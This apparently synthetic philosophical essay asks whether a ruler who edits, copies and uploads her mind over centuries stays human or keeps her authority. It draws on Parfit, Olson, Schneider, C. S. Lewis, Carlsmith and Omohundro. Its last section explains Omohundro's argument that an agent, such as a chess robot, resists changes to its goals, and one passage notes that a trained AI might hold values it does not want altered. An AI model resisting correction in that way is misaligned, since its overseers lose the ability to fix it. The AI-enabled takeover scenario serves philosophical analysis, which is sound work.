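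The president gradually gives up three things that might make someone fit to rule humans. She becomes less vulnerable, because she can no longer suffer much of what her subjects do. She stops depending on them for work and company. She also stops sharing their fate. If her government lets a chemical plant poison the rivers, her subjects have to drink the water, but her copies need only electricity. At seventy she has already lost a little of this shared fate if she has stopped aging and her subjects haven't. By three hundred and sixty she has none of it, and she remembers grief as if it had happened to someone else.

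She might still govern well, as a surgeon can treat cancer without having had it. With records of billions of lives, she might predict what a policy would do to a grieving family better than any human minister could. But predicting the effect wouldn't give her a reason to care about the family, and her earlier edits may have removed the feelings that once did.

### Whether human weakness has restrained rulers

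Stalin and Mao both grew old, could feel pain and hunger, and needed other people, yet millions starved under each of them. Bostrom lists murder, rape, genocide and torture among the things that come from human nature, and he is right that being human has never been enough to make somebody safe with power. Physical vulnerability and dependence on others may still have restrained some rulers, who might have been worse without them.

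Dependence on other people has the best record of restraining rulers, though it seldom works through sympathy. A dictator who cared nothing for his officials still had to keep enough of them content. The president escaped this restraint when AI systems replaced her army and ministries. She was still an ordinary woman of about sixty at the time and had edited nothing about herself.

Shared fate may have helped too, since the leaders of nuclear powers have had to live on the planet that a war would ruin. Kennedy and Khrushchev each had a family there as well. If the president kept copies of herself on several other planets, she would lose less in a war on Earth. Nobody can measure how much shared fate has mattered, because every past ruler had a single body that could die.

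Fear can restrain rulers, but frightened rulers often kill people who might threaten them. Deleting a ruler's fear could remove one motive for terror while making her more reckless about everything else.

Bostrom argues that peace depends on laws and institutions with the power to enforce them. He points out that the tallest 90% of a population could in principle kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but this doesn't happen. Institutions can work even when citizens differ greatly in strength or intelligence, so he expects a society of variously enhanced people to hold together. This is a good answer to fears about a future with many posthumans, none of them dominant, but it doesn't cover a ruler who commands the police who would have to arrest her. Her loss of human feeling is a smaller and more speculative danger than her immunity from arrest, but it would be harder to reverse, because nobody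 could appeal to feelings she no longer had.

### Whether an enhanced ruler could outrank her subjects

The president might also claim that her improved mind gives her a higher moral status than ordinary people, so that her interests count for more than theirs. Buchanan doubts that such a status is possible. If personhood is a threshold, a being that reasons ten times as well as ordinary people has the same status as they do, just as students who score 60% and 95% both pass an exam.

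Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, disagrees. He argues that a creature can't adequately describe what it would take to reach a moral status above its own. A mouse couldn't explain what makes a person special, and we shouldn't expect to be able to describe a status above personhood. He therefore argues by induction from known cases that such statuses exist, and concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating beings that have them. But if nobody can say what the higher status requires, the president's subjects can't check whether she has reached it. They would have to take her word for it, and she would gain a great deal by lying.

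*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further and argues that philosophers who base moral status on respect for persons are committed to a higher threshold of moral status for the radically enhanced. This worry has some basis, because if better mental capacities lift humans above rats, it seems arbitrary that no further improvement could lift anybody above humans. Buchanan can reply that persons differ from rats in kind, because they can recognise reasons and hold one another to account, while faster reasoning is only a difference in degree. That reply works fairly well in the president's case, since her edits mostly gave her more memory and more time.

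If Buchanan is wrong, ordinary people could become less protected. Many people think it is permissible to kill a rat to save a human, and someone might similarly think it permissible to kill a human to save a being of higher status. Douglas (2013) accepts that status-raising enhancements might make ordinary people less immune to permissible harm, but answers that the overall distribution of immunity needn't get worse, since the enhanced would gain protection. That might be some comfort if enhancement were open to everyone, but in the president's country 50 million people would lose protection so that one ruler could gain it.

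*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray 2020) points by its title to the opposite possibility, that enhancement could lower a being's moral status. One argument for this would base moral status on vulnerability. A mind that can switch off its own pain needs less protection from others, so on this view the president's claim to protection would weaken with every edit. But she could still lose her life and her plans, and people who feel little pain today don't have fewer rights because of it.

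The president could get most of what she wanted without a higher moral status. If she made 60 million copies of herself, and each counted equally as a person, they would outnumber the 50 million human citizens and she would win any vote or plain count of interests. Buchanan's threshold keeps any one copy from outranking a citizen, but it does not limit how many copies she may make. A constitution that gave emulations equal rights would need a separate rule about copying, for instance that all copies of one person share a single vote.

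Even a higher status wouldn't give the president the authority to rule. She might compare herself to a parent and her subjects to children, who should accept that adults know better. Agar discusses a version of this comparison, but he applies it to personal choices rather than politics. He thinks we should stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army because the adult she will become would probably reject the choice. Most children want to grow up, so the adult's judgement has authority over them. People who don't expect to become radically enhanced have no such future self, and he thinks they can reject the judgement of a superior mind that finds their deepest commitments worthless. The president's citizens could reject her judgement for the same reason, unless she had already decided to enhance them all.

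## Whether a ruler changed step by step is still the same person

Official histories in the president's country might describe one woman who has ruled for more than three hundred years. Her opponents could reply that she was replaced by somebody else long ago, a few edits at a time. If they are right, the present ruler may not be guilty of the killings in the takeover, but she may also hold an office that nobody gave her.

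### Direct links and chains of links

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished two ways a later mind can be related to an earlier one. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories and intentions. It is strong if, over any day, a person keeps at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone actually keeps over a day. Psychological continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being eight can still be continuous with that child if each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

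Personal identity can't consist in strong connectedness, because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness isn't. Parfit was strongly connected to himself on the previous day, and so on back through the years, but he had few memories of any particular day twenty years earlier. A person loses some links and gains others each day, so neighbouring days can share thousands of links while the first and last days share very few. Identity might instead consist in continuity. On the psychological criterion Parfit sets out, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the two are continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it hasn't branched into two people.

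Suppose the president edits her mind every year from the age of sixty-one. Each edit keeps 98% of her current traits, and every trait is equally likely to be lost, however long she has had it. If the losses are independent and she never restores a lost trait, the share of her original traits left after *n* edits is 0.98ⁿ.

| Edits | Her age | Share of her traits at sixty that remain |
|---|---|---|
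| 1 | 61 | 98% |
| 10 | 70 | 82% |
| 35 | 95 | 49% |
| 100 | 160 | 13% |
| 228 | 288 | 1% |
| 300 | 360 | 0.2% |

No single step looks large, because the ruler is as close at 360 to herself at 359 as she was at 61 to herself at 60. If traits are a fair sample of her mental links, every edit leaves her far above Parfit's halfway mark, so the chain of strong connections never breaks. She therefore ends up continuous with the woman she was at 60, even though almost no direct connections between them remain.

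The calculation gives every trait equal weight, although losing her guilt would change her more than losing a taste for olives. It also assumes that the edits are spread evenly across her mind. If every edit changed the same tenth, the other nine-tenths would survive any number of edits. People who never edit their minds also lose psychological links to their earlier selves, as Parfit's twenty-year example shows, but they die before they lose this many.

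### Survival by degrees

Parfit gives a reason to doubt that any single one of the three hundred edits ended the original president. He imagines a series of operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing to him. In each later one, they replace slightly more of his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at thirty, until in the last they destroy his body and build a replica of her. The person who wakes up after the last operation clearly isn't Parfit. But it is hard to believe that somewhere in the series a few extra cells make the difference between his living and dying, especially when no evidence could ever show where.

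He concludes that in the middle cases the question of whether he survives has no answer, even for someone who knows everything that happened. He compares it to a club that stops meeting for some years, after which a few members start a club with the same name and rules. Unless the old rules cover the case, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is the same club. Parfit (1973) had earlier written that a person's identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and has degrees in its nature. If a court in the president's country needed a date on which she became someone else, it would have to choose one, as legislators choose an age of adulthood.

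Parfit held that connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, whatever causes them. Parfit (1971) suggested in *Personal Identity* that connectedness mattered more, but by 1984 he knew of no argument for ranking either above the other. He still denied that continuity alone is enough. Suppose someone knows that in two days she will remember only what happens tomorrow. Her chain of memories will be unbroken, but most people would deeply regret such a loss.

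The philosopher David Lewis went further and made connectedness necessary for identity. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), he accepted that if a body outlived its psychological connections to its past, a different person would come to occupy it. So Lewis would have to say that a ruler with no connections left to the woman of sixty is someone else. On the psychological criterion she is the same person, though she has kept only part of what matters.

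This gives the president less reason to want permanent power for herself. In his 1971 paper, Parfit imagined beings who reproduce by dividing, and said the first of them would be about as distant from a remote successor as he was from his great-great-grandson. If the president at sixty cares about the 360-year-old ruler only as much as she would about such a descendant, keeping power for that ruler is more like founding a dynasty than saving her own life. She might still want her constitution to last, but a loyal heir could preserve it. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a similar difficulty for anyone who hopes to live on as a posthuman. People who think identity is just a matter of patterns have to explain why they should want to survive that way, while people with the more intuitive view have to explain how they could survive the change at all.

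### Bodies and emulations

Eric Olson, in *To be human is to be animal*, defends animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism. If he is right, the president remains the same individual as long as her body stays alive, however much she edits her mind. Seemuth Whaley (2021), in *Are We Animals?*, uses a brain transplant to show how animalism differs from psychological theories. Suppose surgeons move the president's brain into a younger body and keep her old body alive for its organs. Psychological theories imply that she wakes up in the younger body, but many animalists would say that she is the old body, which no longer has a brain.

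The two views disagree even more sharply about uploading. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that even if a computer could be conscious, it wouldn't follow that any of us could become a person in a computer, just as the existence of gods wouldn't show that we could become gods. Copying information out of an organism doesn't move the organism. So if the scan destroyed the president's brain, she died in the scanner, and a being that took no part in the coup has governed ever since. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) also asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it moved nobody. Parfit thinks it would, since he regards destruction followed by replication as about as good as ordinary survival.

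The philosopher Susan Schneider has doubts about radical enhancement even when people keep their bodies. Her book *Artificial You* opens with a scene set in 2045 at a "Center for Mind Design", where customers can buy upgrades such as a genius for mathematics, according to the Library of Congress (2025). In an extract published in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she warns that after too many changes the person who remains may not be the customer, and that people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it.

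Schneider thinks someone who changes in this way may die, depending on which theory of the person is correct. Parfit would say that in many such cases, there is no answer to whether she will die. On his view, once she knows which memories and desires she will keep, she isn't missing any fact and can decide whether the change is worth making.

### Several successors and one office

Copying creates a problem for psychological theories. Suppose engineers scan the president's brain when she is 160, destroying it in the process, and start two emulations from the scan. Both are psychologically continuous with her in the same way, so nothing could make only one of them the president. They can't both be her either, because she was one person and they are two.

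The usual solution is that a person survives only if no branching occurs. Olson finds this arbitrary, because the second upload has no effect on the first and it is hard to see how it could stop the first from preserving her. Stranger still, if the scan did no damage, the rule would make the woman who got up from the scanner someone new, merely because an emulation was now equally continuous with her earlier self.

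Parfit accepts that neither copy is identical to the original but denies that this is a loss. In the 1971 paper he asks how a double success could be a failure. He compares someone who fears division as death to a man who thinks a drug would kill him because it would double his years of life, except that after division the extra years would run side by side.

This is a good answer about survival, but it doesn't settle who governs. If two people inherit the president's memories and give an army different orders, they can't both have final control of it. They would need a rule for choosing, such as forming a committee or drawing lots, and their memories of being president don't provide one.

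The copies might agree about nearly everything at first, but they would diverge if they edited themselves separately. If each edit removed a random 2% of a copy's traits, two copies would share only 24% of the original's traits after 35 edits each, and about 1% after 114.

Schneider identifies the person by following the body. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which she discusses, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android, but afterwards he finds himself still lying in the scanner. The android receives his possessions and legal identity, and Jake goes to live in a colony on the moon. Schneider thinks the man on the moon is the real Jake because he has followed an unbroken path through space and time. By that test, a president who survived her scan would keep whatever claim she had to the office, even if the emulation had all the passwords,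 and the office would be vacant if the scan killed her.

Old scans would produce more claimants. Olson imagines that a British society wants a replica of Ludwig Wittgenstein to question about his philosophy, while an Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself. Both would have to do the same thing with the same brain scan. In the president's country, rebels might steal the scan of her at sixty that the regime keeps for its stored judge, run it, and announce that the real president had returned. Their candidate would have all the traits that the president had at sixty, while the woman in the palace would have 0.2% of them, so connectedness favours the rebels' candidate. But if the woman in the palace had stayed in her own body, she would have the unbroken history, and both Olson's and Schneider's tests would favour her.

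### Guilt for the takeover

A natural starting point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, is that only the person who committed a crime can be guilty of it. But according to Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Olson and David Shoemaker argue that being the same individual is irrelevant to moral responsibility, for which psychological continuity may be crucial. Gurba disagrees and thinks any account of identity has ethical implications. If Olson is right about both identity and responsibility, the president died in the scanner, but her emulation might still be morally responsible for what she did.

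Parfit thinks people deserve less punishment for a crime as their connections to the earlier self who committed it weaken. He imagines a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. The crime was serious, but he may no longer deserve punishment. Parfit compares such a later self to an accomplice, whose guilt depends on how closely he was involved.

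The president has a weaker excuse than the prizewinner because she chose her edits, including the one that removed her guilt. If enough change always cancelled a crime, criminals could escape punishment by editing themselves. Parfit's view allows this reply, since he says that judging such cases would usually require knowing what caused the change. At three hundred and sixty, she is also still keeping power from people who never agreed to her rule, and she is responsible for that even if a different person carried out the takeover.

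Her opponents could also remove her without settling what she deserves. Parfit points out that the case for detaining a dangerous person depends on what the person is like now. If she still commands the army and would use it against a free election, her opponents have a reason to stop her even if she is innocent of everything her earlier self did.

### Promises that outlast their makers

Suppose the president promised at sixty to hold free elections in two hundred years. When the date arrives, she has less than 2% of her old traits and says that an earlier self made the promise. Parfit thinks it plausible that an obligation weakens as the person who made it becomes less connected to her earlier self. He doesn't think this lets people escape their commitments whenever they like, because others can answer "It was you" and can often tell when the excuse is insincere. But a ruler who controls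 the police can ignore their objections.

A stronger reply is that she can't keep the office while discarding the promise. If she is the same person, the promise is hers, and if she is only the latest holder of the office, she inherits its commitments, as a new government inherits treaties and debts. She could reject both descriptions, but then her only claim to the office would be that nobody can remove her.

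Long-lived people might also try to bind their later selves. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask. Normally someone who was made a promise can release the person who made it, just as a general can cancel his earlier order even if it was to ignore his later ones. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that this cynical landowner can't release her from it.

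AI systems that followed the stored judge instead of the living president would be in much the same position as the wife. Their loyalty to the woman of sixty would help her subjects if she had grown crueller since then. But if she had been cruel at sixty and now wanted to hold elections, the same loyalty would lead them to stop her.

### Succession without a vote

The president lost any democratic mandate when she cancelled the election. The case is harder if the ruler won power honestly. Suppose 60% of voters chose a woman to be president for life, and she then made the same yearly edits. If we count a new self each time half the remaining traits have gone, she is replaced about every 35 years, or eight times in three centuries. Parfit says that speakers can choose where to draw such lines, so the number eight isn't a further fact about her. But wherever we draw them, the voters judged only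 the woman they knew. Her rule comes to resemble a dynasty in which every monarch designs her own heir and passes on her name and office. When an ordinary dictator dies, other people at least have a chance to object to the successor, but they don't get that chance here because the office is never vacant.

The ruler's mandate would expire even if she remained the same person. Democracies hold elections every few years because voters change their minds and children grow up who never had a vote. After three centuries, even an unedited ruler would be governing millions of people who had never chosen her. Whether she is still the same person matters more when power is granted to a particular individual, as when a constitution names one woman as its guardian for life. A much later self could claim that post only by showing that she is still the woman the constitution names.

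### A tyrant who never changes

A tyrant could pass every test of identity. Suppose the president refuses all edits, stays in her own body, makes no copies and somehow keeps all her memories and desires for three hundred years. Parfit, Olson, Lewis and Schneider could all agree that she is the woman who took power, and her guilt would be as clear as on the first day. That clarity is all her subjects would gain from her staying the same, and they would be better off if she had edited herself into a different person who restored free elections.

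Parfit thought weaker connections could sometimes be better, even for the person who had them. He imagined hypnosis removing his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life, and said the improvement would more than make up for the lost connections. He therefore rejected the view that keeping nine-tenths of the connections is nine-tenths as good as surviving, because it ignores whether the new features are good or bad.

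The president's subjects have even less reason to value the links for their own sake. Whether she is the same woman affects whether they may punish her for the takeover and whether an old promise or grant of authority still applies to her, but a famine under her rule would be equally bad either way.

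## The view that those who design others' values step outside humanity

A president who stayed in her own body and never edited her mind would still be human by every account discussed so far. In *The Abolition of Man* (1944), the literary scholar C. S. Lewis argued that people in her position could still lose their humanity by deciding what everyone else will value.

### From a school textbook to the Conditioners

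Lewis began his lectures on education with a textbook telling schoolchildren that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis thought the man was also claiming that the waterfall deserves such feelings. He believed that some responses to the world are right and others wrong, and he used the Chinese word "Tao" ("the Way") for the moral law he found in Confucian, Hindu, Greek, Jewish and Christian writing. This is a form of moral realism, the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks.

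Lewis gives the example of a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. The father believes it, so he is passing on the best he has. A modern teacher who thinks such feelings are neither right nor wrong might still want boys to have them, because soldiers who feel that way protect everyone else. Lewis says the father initiates the boy, while the teacher merely "conditions" him. He compares the father to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, and the teacher to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

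Lewis then asks who would benefit from a complete science of the mind. He argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. Whoever owns the aeroplanes, for example, can refuse to carry other people, or can bomb them. If one generation learned to give its descendants any values it liked, everyone born later would live by its choices, however wonderful their machines. He imagines a single dominant age (the thirtieth century in an early edition, the hundredth in later ones) in which a few hundred people rule many billions.

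C. S. Lewis calls these rulers the Conditioners. Earlier educators had odd plans, such as Locke's wish that children should have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry, but mothers, nurses and children mostly defeated those plans. Those educators also believed the same moral law bound them and their pupils. The Conditioners would have the power to carry out their plans, and they would regard conscience as something they manufacture.

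Lewis argues that the Conditioners, his name for those who design others' values, have nothing to guide their choices. Suppose they have to decide whether future people will feel a sense of duty. They can't appeal to duty, because they are deciding whether to keep it. They can't appeal to the survival of the species either, since they must also decide whether anyone will go on caring about that. Lewis says they couldn't settle the matter by providing what most people want, such as food, sex, art and a long life. People don't all like the same things, and even if they did, the Conditioners would need some reason to work hard for other people's pleasure. He concludes that the only motive left is "I want", which nobody can debunk because it was never offered as a justification. The Conditioners' choices would then depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather.

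Lewis thinks the Conditioners stop being human when they put themselves above the moral law that everyone else lives under, even if their bodies don't change. "It is not that they are bad men," he writes. "They are not men at all." By "men" he means human beings, so he isn't predicting that power will corrupt them. The president could cross this line when she approves the design for her loyal digital citizens, before she has made any edits to herself.

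### The steps of the argument

The table sets out the argument in order. Steps 5 and 7 are conclusions from earlier steps, and the others are premises.

| Step | Claim | Does it depend on moral realism? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New power over nature gives some people power over others. | No |
| 2 | If one generation could choose its descendants' values, a few of its members would rule everyone born later. | No |
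| 3 | To choose everyone's values, those few must treat all values, including their own, as products. | No |
| 4 | Nobody can treat a value as a product and also use it as a standard. | Partly, since it assumes that a standard needs authority from outside the people who use it |
| 5 | So the designers can only follow their strongest impulse. | Only through step 4 |
| 6 | Being fully human means living under a moral law that binds everyone. | Yes |
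| 7 | So the designers are no longer human, and the people they design are artefacts. | Through step 6 |
| 8 | Rule is tyranny unless rulers and ruled both recognise such a law. | Yes, if the law they recognise has to be real |

Step 3 may not be true of every ruler. The president might believe that her constitution is just, and teach her citizens to love it as the Roman father taught his son to love Rome. Her motives would be closer to the grown bird's than to the poultry-keeper's. Lewis could reply that new ideologies take one piece of traditional morality and ignore the rest, and that she ignores the duty to keep faith with the voters. But that would only make her a bad ruler, and Lewis says the Conditioners' trouble isn't that they are bad.

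If there is no such law, step 6 implies that either nobody has ever been human or being human means believing something false. The novelist Ayn Rand made a different objection to the same step in the margins of her copy of the book, where she wrote that Lewis was equating being human with following tradition. Lewisiana, a website about Lewis, reproduces her notes.

### If moral truths exist

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man* (2024), takes the argument seriously because he thinks some people alive today could become Conditioners. He finds it worryingly plausible, though far from certain, that advanced AI will let a dictator or small group settle the values of the future. He adds that a worldwide democratic decision would leave part of the problem unsolved. If all 8 billion people voted and 10 trillion people lived afterwards, each voter would have chosen for 1,250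 later people.

Carlsmith also points out that people who build AI systems can't avoid shaping the systems' values. An artificial mind has no natural character that they could leave alone, and careless training might produce a mind that kills people.

Carlsmith complains that Lewis often doesn't make clear whether he is describing a world with moral truths or one without them, so he examines the two separately. In the first case, moral truths exist but the Conditioners don't believe in them. They might do terrible things, or keep a few moral rules while losing the point of them. Even if they did everything right, they would by their own account be imposing their own preferences. Carlsmith accepts that these worries would be real. He leans against moral realism but isn't confident enough to dismiss it, and he wants humanity to be able to notice if it is true. The president's regime would fail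 to preserve this ability if it stopped its AI judges from reasoning about ethics.

Knowing the moral truth wouldn't entitle someone to install it in other people's heads. As Carlsmith says, Christians don't have to endorse inquisitions, and a true morality might forbid brainwashing people into accepting it. So even if moral realism is true, the difference between teaching and conditioning depends on what the teacher does to the pupil as well as on whether the teacher believes the lesson.

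### If there are no moral truths

Carlsmith thinks Lewis never faces the possibility that moral realism is false. Lewis warns that without objective value all rule is tyranny, but a view can be true even if its consequences are frightening. If the president had no objective authority, convincing herself that she did would only make her tyranny harder to notice.

Lewis's reasoning would also condemn ordinary parents. If there is no moral law for the Roman father to pass on, he is like Lewis's poultry-keeper, who raises birds for his own purposes, because whatever he teaches reflects only what he wants. The same is true of a mother who teaches her small daughter to share. She can't avoid the problem by asking what the girl would want on reflection, since a young child has no settled values. Carlsmith thinks adults are partly unformed too, and that friends, lovers and artists keep reshaping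 one another.

Carlsmith answers step 4 by saying that people can judge a change to their values with the values they have now. Suppose engineers offered to make everyone love cruelty instead of joy. People could refuse because they love joy and can see what world would follow. They would know that science could alter that love, but it would still guide them. He compares this to language, since people can talk sensibly about dogs today even though they could redefine "dog" to mean cats.

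This is a good reply, and without step 4 Lewis can't conclude that the designers have only impulses left. However, it shows only that designers can have standards, and those standards may be terrible. If the president values obedience above everything, she can choose obedient citizens without any confusion.

Part of Lewis's objection also still applies to the president's edits to herself. She once made herself certain that her constitution was just. She could use the values she had at the time to judge whether to make that edit, but her certainty afterwards is no evidence that she chose well, because the edit would have made her equally certain that an unjust constitution was just.

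Carlsmith next argues that people whose values somebody else chose are not necessarily less free. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. Somebody diverts it towards another button that instead creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. Bob receives a machine that can produce either joy or paperclips. He will choose joy, as his creator predicted, but nobody forces him to, and he can think about it for as long as he likes. Carlsmith considers Bob as free as anyone else, since everybody's character has causes. Breaking into Alice's house and rewriting her brain while she slept would be very different, because she would already have values.

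On this account, the president doesn't brainwash her digital citizens by creating them. But Carlsmith says that a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might still be a tyrant. He also lists other possible problems with creating people. The new people might be unhappy with the values they were given, their makers might owe them resources and rights, and people who already existed might object.

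Training an AI system may be more like changing an existing person's values than creating a new person. Carlsmith notes that developers adjust the same system repeatedly, and that at some point it might have values it doesn't want them to change. He thinks that if such a system has moral status, its developers have to ask whether they are doing something like brainwashing.

Carlsmith thinks that when someone tries to influence a person who already exists, it matters whether that person consents, understands what is happening and is free to refuse. He also thinks the method matters. He is generally happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his brain.

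Carlsmith allows exceptions for self-defence and the defence of others. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks firing it would be permissible, since it would be permissible to shoot him dead. Firing it at a law-abiding neighbour who just wanted to stack boxes of paperclips in her garden would be different. By the same reasoning, rebels might be justified in rewriting the president's mind if nothing else would stop her from killing people, but she would not be justified in rewriting theirs just because they disliked her constitution.

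Carlsmith also denies that it is always better to leave the future's values to chance and natural selection, which produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. But he thinks humanity is nowhere near ready to choose those values, and should become much wiser before making any choice it can't undo.

### Self-knowledge as a guide

An earlier reply, Jordan's *The Invention of Man* (2008), focuses on people who change themselves. Jordan imagines that neuroscience is complete and that anyone can alter any of their own motives. Lewis thought that people who had left the moral law could only compare the strength of their impulses. Jordan answers that the strength of an impulse depends on a person's existing motives, so nobody making the comparison stands outside all values.

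Jordan gives the example of a man who likes chocolate and wishes he didn't. The man could follow whichever desire was stronger at the time, but he could also find out why he likes chocolate, what part it has played in his life, and how eating it affects his health and other people, then decide with that in mind. Jordan thinks such self-knowledge can guide a person without the Tao, Lewis's term for the moral law that he believed makes people human. Jordan even thinks people could make themselves more human. Lewis counted benevolence as part of the Tao, so a man who edited himself to be more benevolent would become more human by Lewis's own standard.

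Jordan admits that everything depends on the person's state of mind when they make the first change. A man who removed his compassion might be able to restore it later but no longer want to. More self-knowledge would help only if he gained it before making that mistake.

He also says he deliberately set aside the elite Conditioners, so his reply is of limited help to the president's subjects. He hopes that people will become less eager to dominate each other once they understand that the desire is left over from ancient competition for rank, though he concedes that this may be too optimistic. The president could learn exactly why she enjoys power and still enjoy it, and that knowledge wouldn't tell her what her subjects want or make her care about it.

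### Teaching without moral truths

Carlsmith admits that people who reject moral realism have trouble saying how moral teaching differs from conditioning. Suppose he wanted to persuade Alice to care about happiness instead of paperclips. If she has made no factual mistake and there are no moral truths for her to discover, his arguments can look like just another way of altering her mind.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar point about emotivism, the theory that moral judgements only express preferences or feelings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he thought it removes any genuine distinction between manipulating people and dealing with them in other ways. If nobody can give another person a real reason to change their moral views, the only way to change them is to work on that person's emotions. *The Problems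 with Emotivism* (2000) defends his arguments against the theory and notes that he also aimed them at other subjectivist theories.

A teacher who gives reasons may still differ from one who doesn't, because she can be open about what she is doing. A Roman father who believes in dying for one's country can tell his son exactly why he is teaching him to believe in it too. A cynical teacher can't easily say, "I want you to believe this because your death would be useful to me." Lewis's poultry-keeper also depends on the birds not knowing why he is raising them. This difference is about honesty, so it doesn't depend on there being moral truths.

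However, openness about one's reasons is a poor test when the teacher has designed the pupil. The president could tell her digital citizens why she made them love the constitution, and they would thank her. Reasons are also of little use to a three-year-old, who has to learn to share before she can assess arguments for sharing. Her mother isn't merely conditioning her if she lets the girl question the lesson later and perhaps reject it. Habermas feared that designed children would lack this freedom.

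Whether people have that freedom depends on whether they would change their minds if they came across a good reason by their own standards. The number who actually dissent doesn't show this. Nearly all children accept that seven times eight is fifty-six, and nobody takes their agreement as a sign of brainwashing. Suppose the president's citizens learn that a clause in the constitution is causing a famine. Some of them will call for an amendment if they care about hunger as well as the constitution, but if she has made their loyalty outweigh everything else, none of them will, however clear the evidence.

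Lewis describes this sort of criticism. A legitimate reformer, he says, shows that a moral rule conflicts with another that its defenders think more fundamental. He believes this is possible only within the Tao, but it seems to require only that people have several strong values that can conflict. A designer who wanted her citizens to be able to criticise her could give them such values without putting loyalty first. They might still be fairly predictable, like Bob, but they could find fault with what she had done, which the loyalists could not.

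Lewis also thought that only an objective moral law could stand above both rulers and ruled. But chess shows that a rule can apply to everyone without being true independently of what people think. People invented the rules of chess and have changed them since, yet the rules bind the teacher as much as the pupil. In MacIntyre's account of shared activities, or "practices", a beginner has to accept standards that other players set. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his point, even an expert can't become a grandmaster just by announcing it. MacIntyre thinks emotivism is false and wouldn't use this example to defend it.

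Applying the same rules to everyone isn't enough, though, because the rules can favour some people over others. A ban on criticising the constitution wouldn't restrict the president in practice, since she has no wish to criticise it. A more revealing test is whether she would let somebody with different values redesign her mind by the methods she uses on others. Enforcement is also a problem, because the president's subjects can't leave if she breaks the rules, as chess players can when an opponent cheats.

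The psychologist B. F. Skinner was much less worried than Lewis about a science of human behaviour. He said that it abolishes only the "autonomous inner man", and called this a step forward (quoted in idiolect's *Quote #251*, 2010). But he recognised that control could be misused, and advised anyone who wants to prevent this to look at the conditions under which the controller works (extract on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 9* page). In the president's case, loyal AI has removed nearly everything that might restrain her.

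So the contrast between teaching and conditioning can hold without moral realism, if teachers are honest about their reasons, leave their pupils able to disagree and accept the same treatment themselves. But without moral realism there may be no way to show the president that she is mistaken. If she understands all of this and still prefers obedient citizens, she may not have missed any fact. Lewis would say that she has, but that might not help her subjects much. He agreed with Aristotle that badly brought-up people can't see where ethics begins, so she might never recognise what she had missed.

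Without realism, it also makes less sense to say she has left humanity. Her opponents could still say she shapes other people in ways she would never let them shape her, and that she answers to none of them. That is a strong reason to take away her power, and it applies equally to a ruler who believes in moral truths.

They would be wise to reject the other half of step 7, Lewis's claim that the people the Conditioners design are only artefacts. Like the slogan that the president is no longer human, this claim could endanger harmless people, in this case ten billion digital citizens who didn't choose their loyalty.

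## Whether self-modification would freeze a ruler's values, scatter them or improve them

Once the president can rewrite her own mind, she could lock in her current values, lose them through many small edits, or think her way to better ones and adopt those. Each prediction has defenders, most of whom had AI systems or ordinary people in mind.

### Why an agent would protect its values

The case for freezing comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent deciding whether to change its goals can judge the change only by its present goals. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If somebody tries to make it value checkers as well, it resists, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it now plays 100 games of chess a day and would play 50 games of each after the change. The altered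 robot would be satisfied with that, but the unaltered robot makes the decision, and it counts the change as a loss of 50 games of chess a day.

Suppose a president wants her constitution to last. If an engineer offers her an edit to her mind that would make her stop caring about it, she refuses, because she can predict that she would then let it lapse. She also has reason to avoid a persuasive critic who might talk her out of this goal, and to accept an edit that would make her commitment permanent.

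Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A very poor system might take money to adopt a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both cases the agent changes its goals because it is weak. A ruler who has beaten all her rivals is never in that position, so if Omohundro is right, she is less likely to change her goals than almost anyone else.

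But unlike the robot, which has one clear goal, the president wants her constitution to last, wants people to admire her, and sometimes wishes she were less spiteful. If she judges an edit by her present values, she may find that it serves some and harms others. She may also care about being right, in which case she would welcome some changes of mind. Omohundro's argument gives her a reason to protect whatever she cares about most at the time she gets access to the editing equipment, but we can't infer from it what that will be.

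In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes people who make a single belief or preference permanent. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. Someone might also choose a self-preserving preference, such as wanting to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to do so. The person would never ask engineers to undo the edit, even though they still could.

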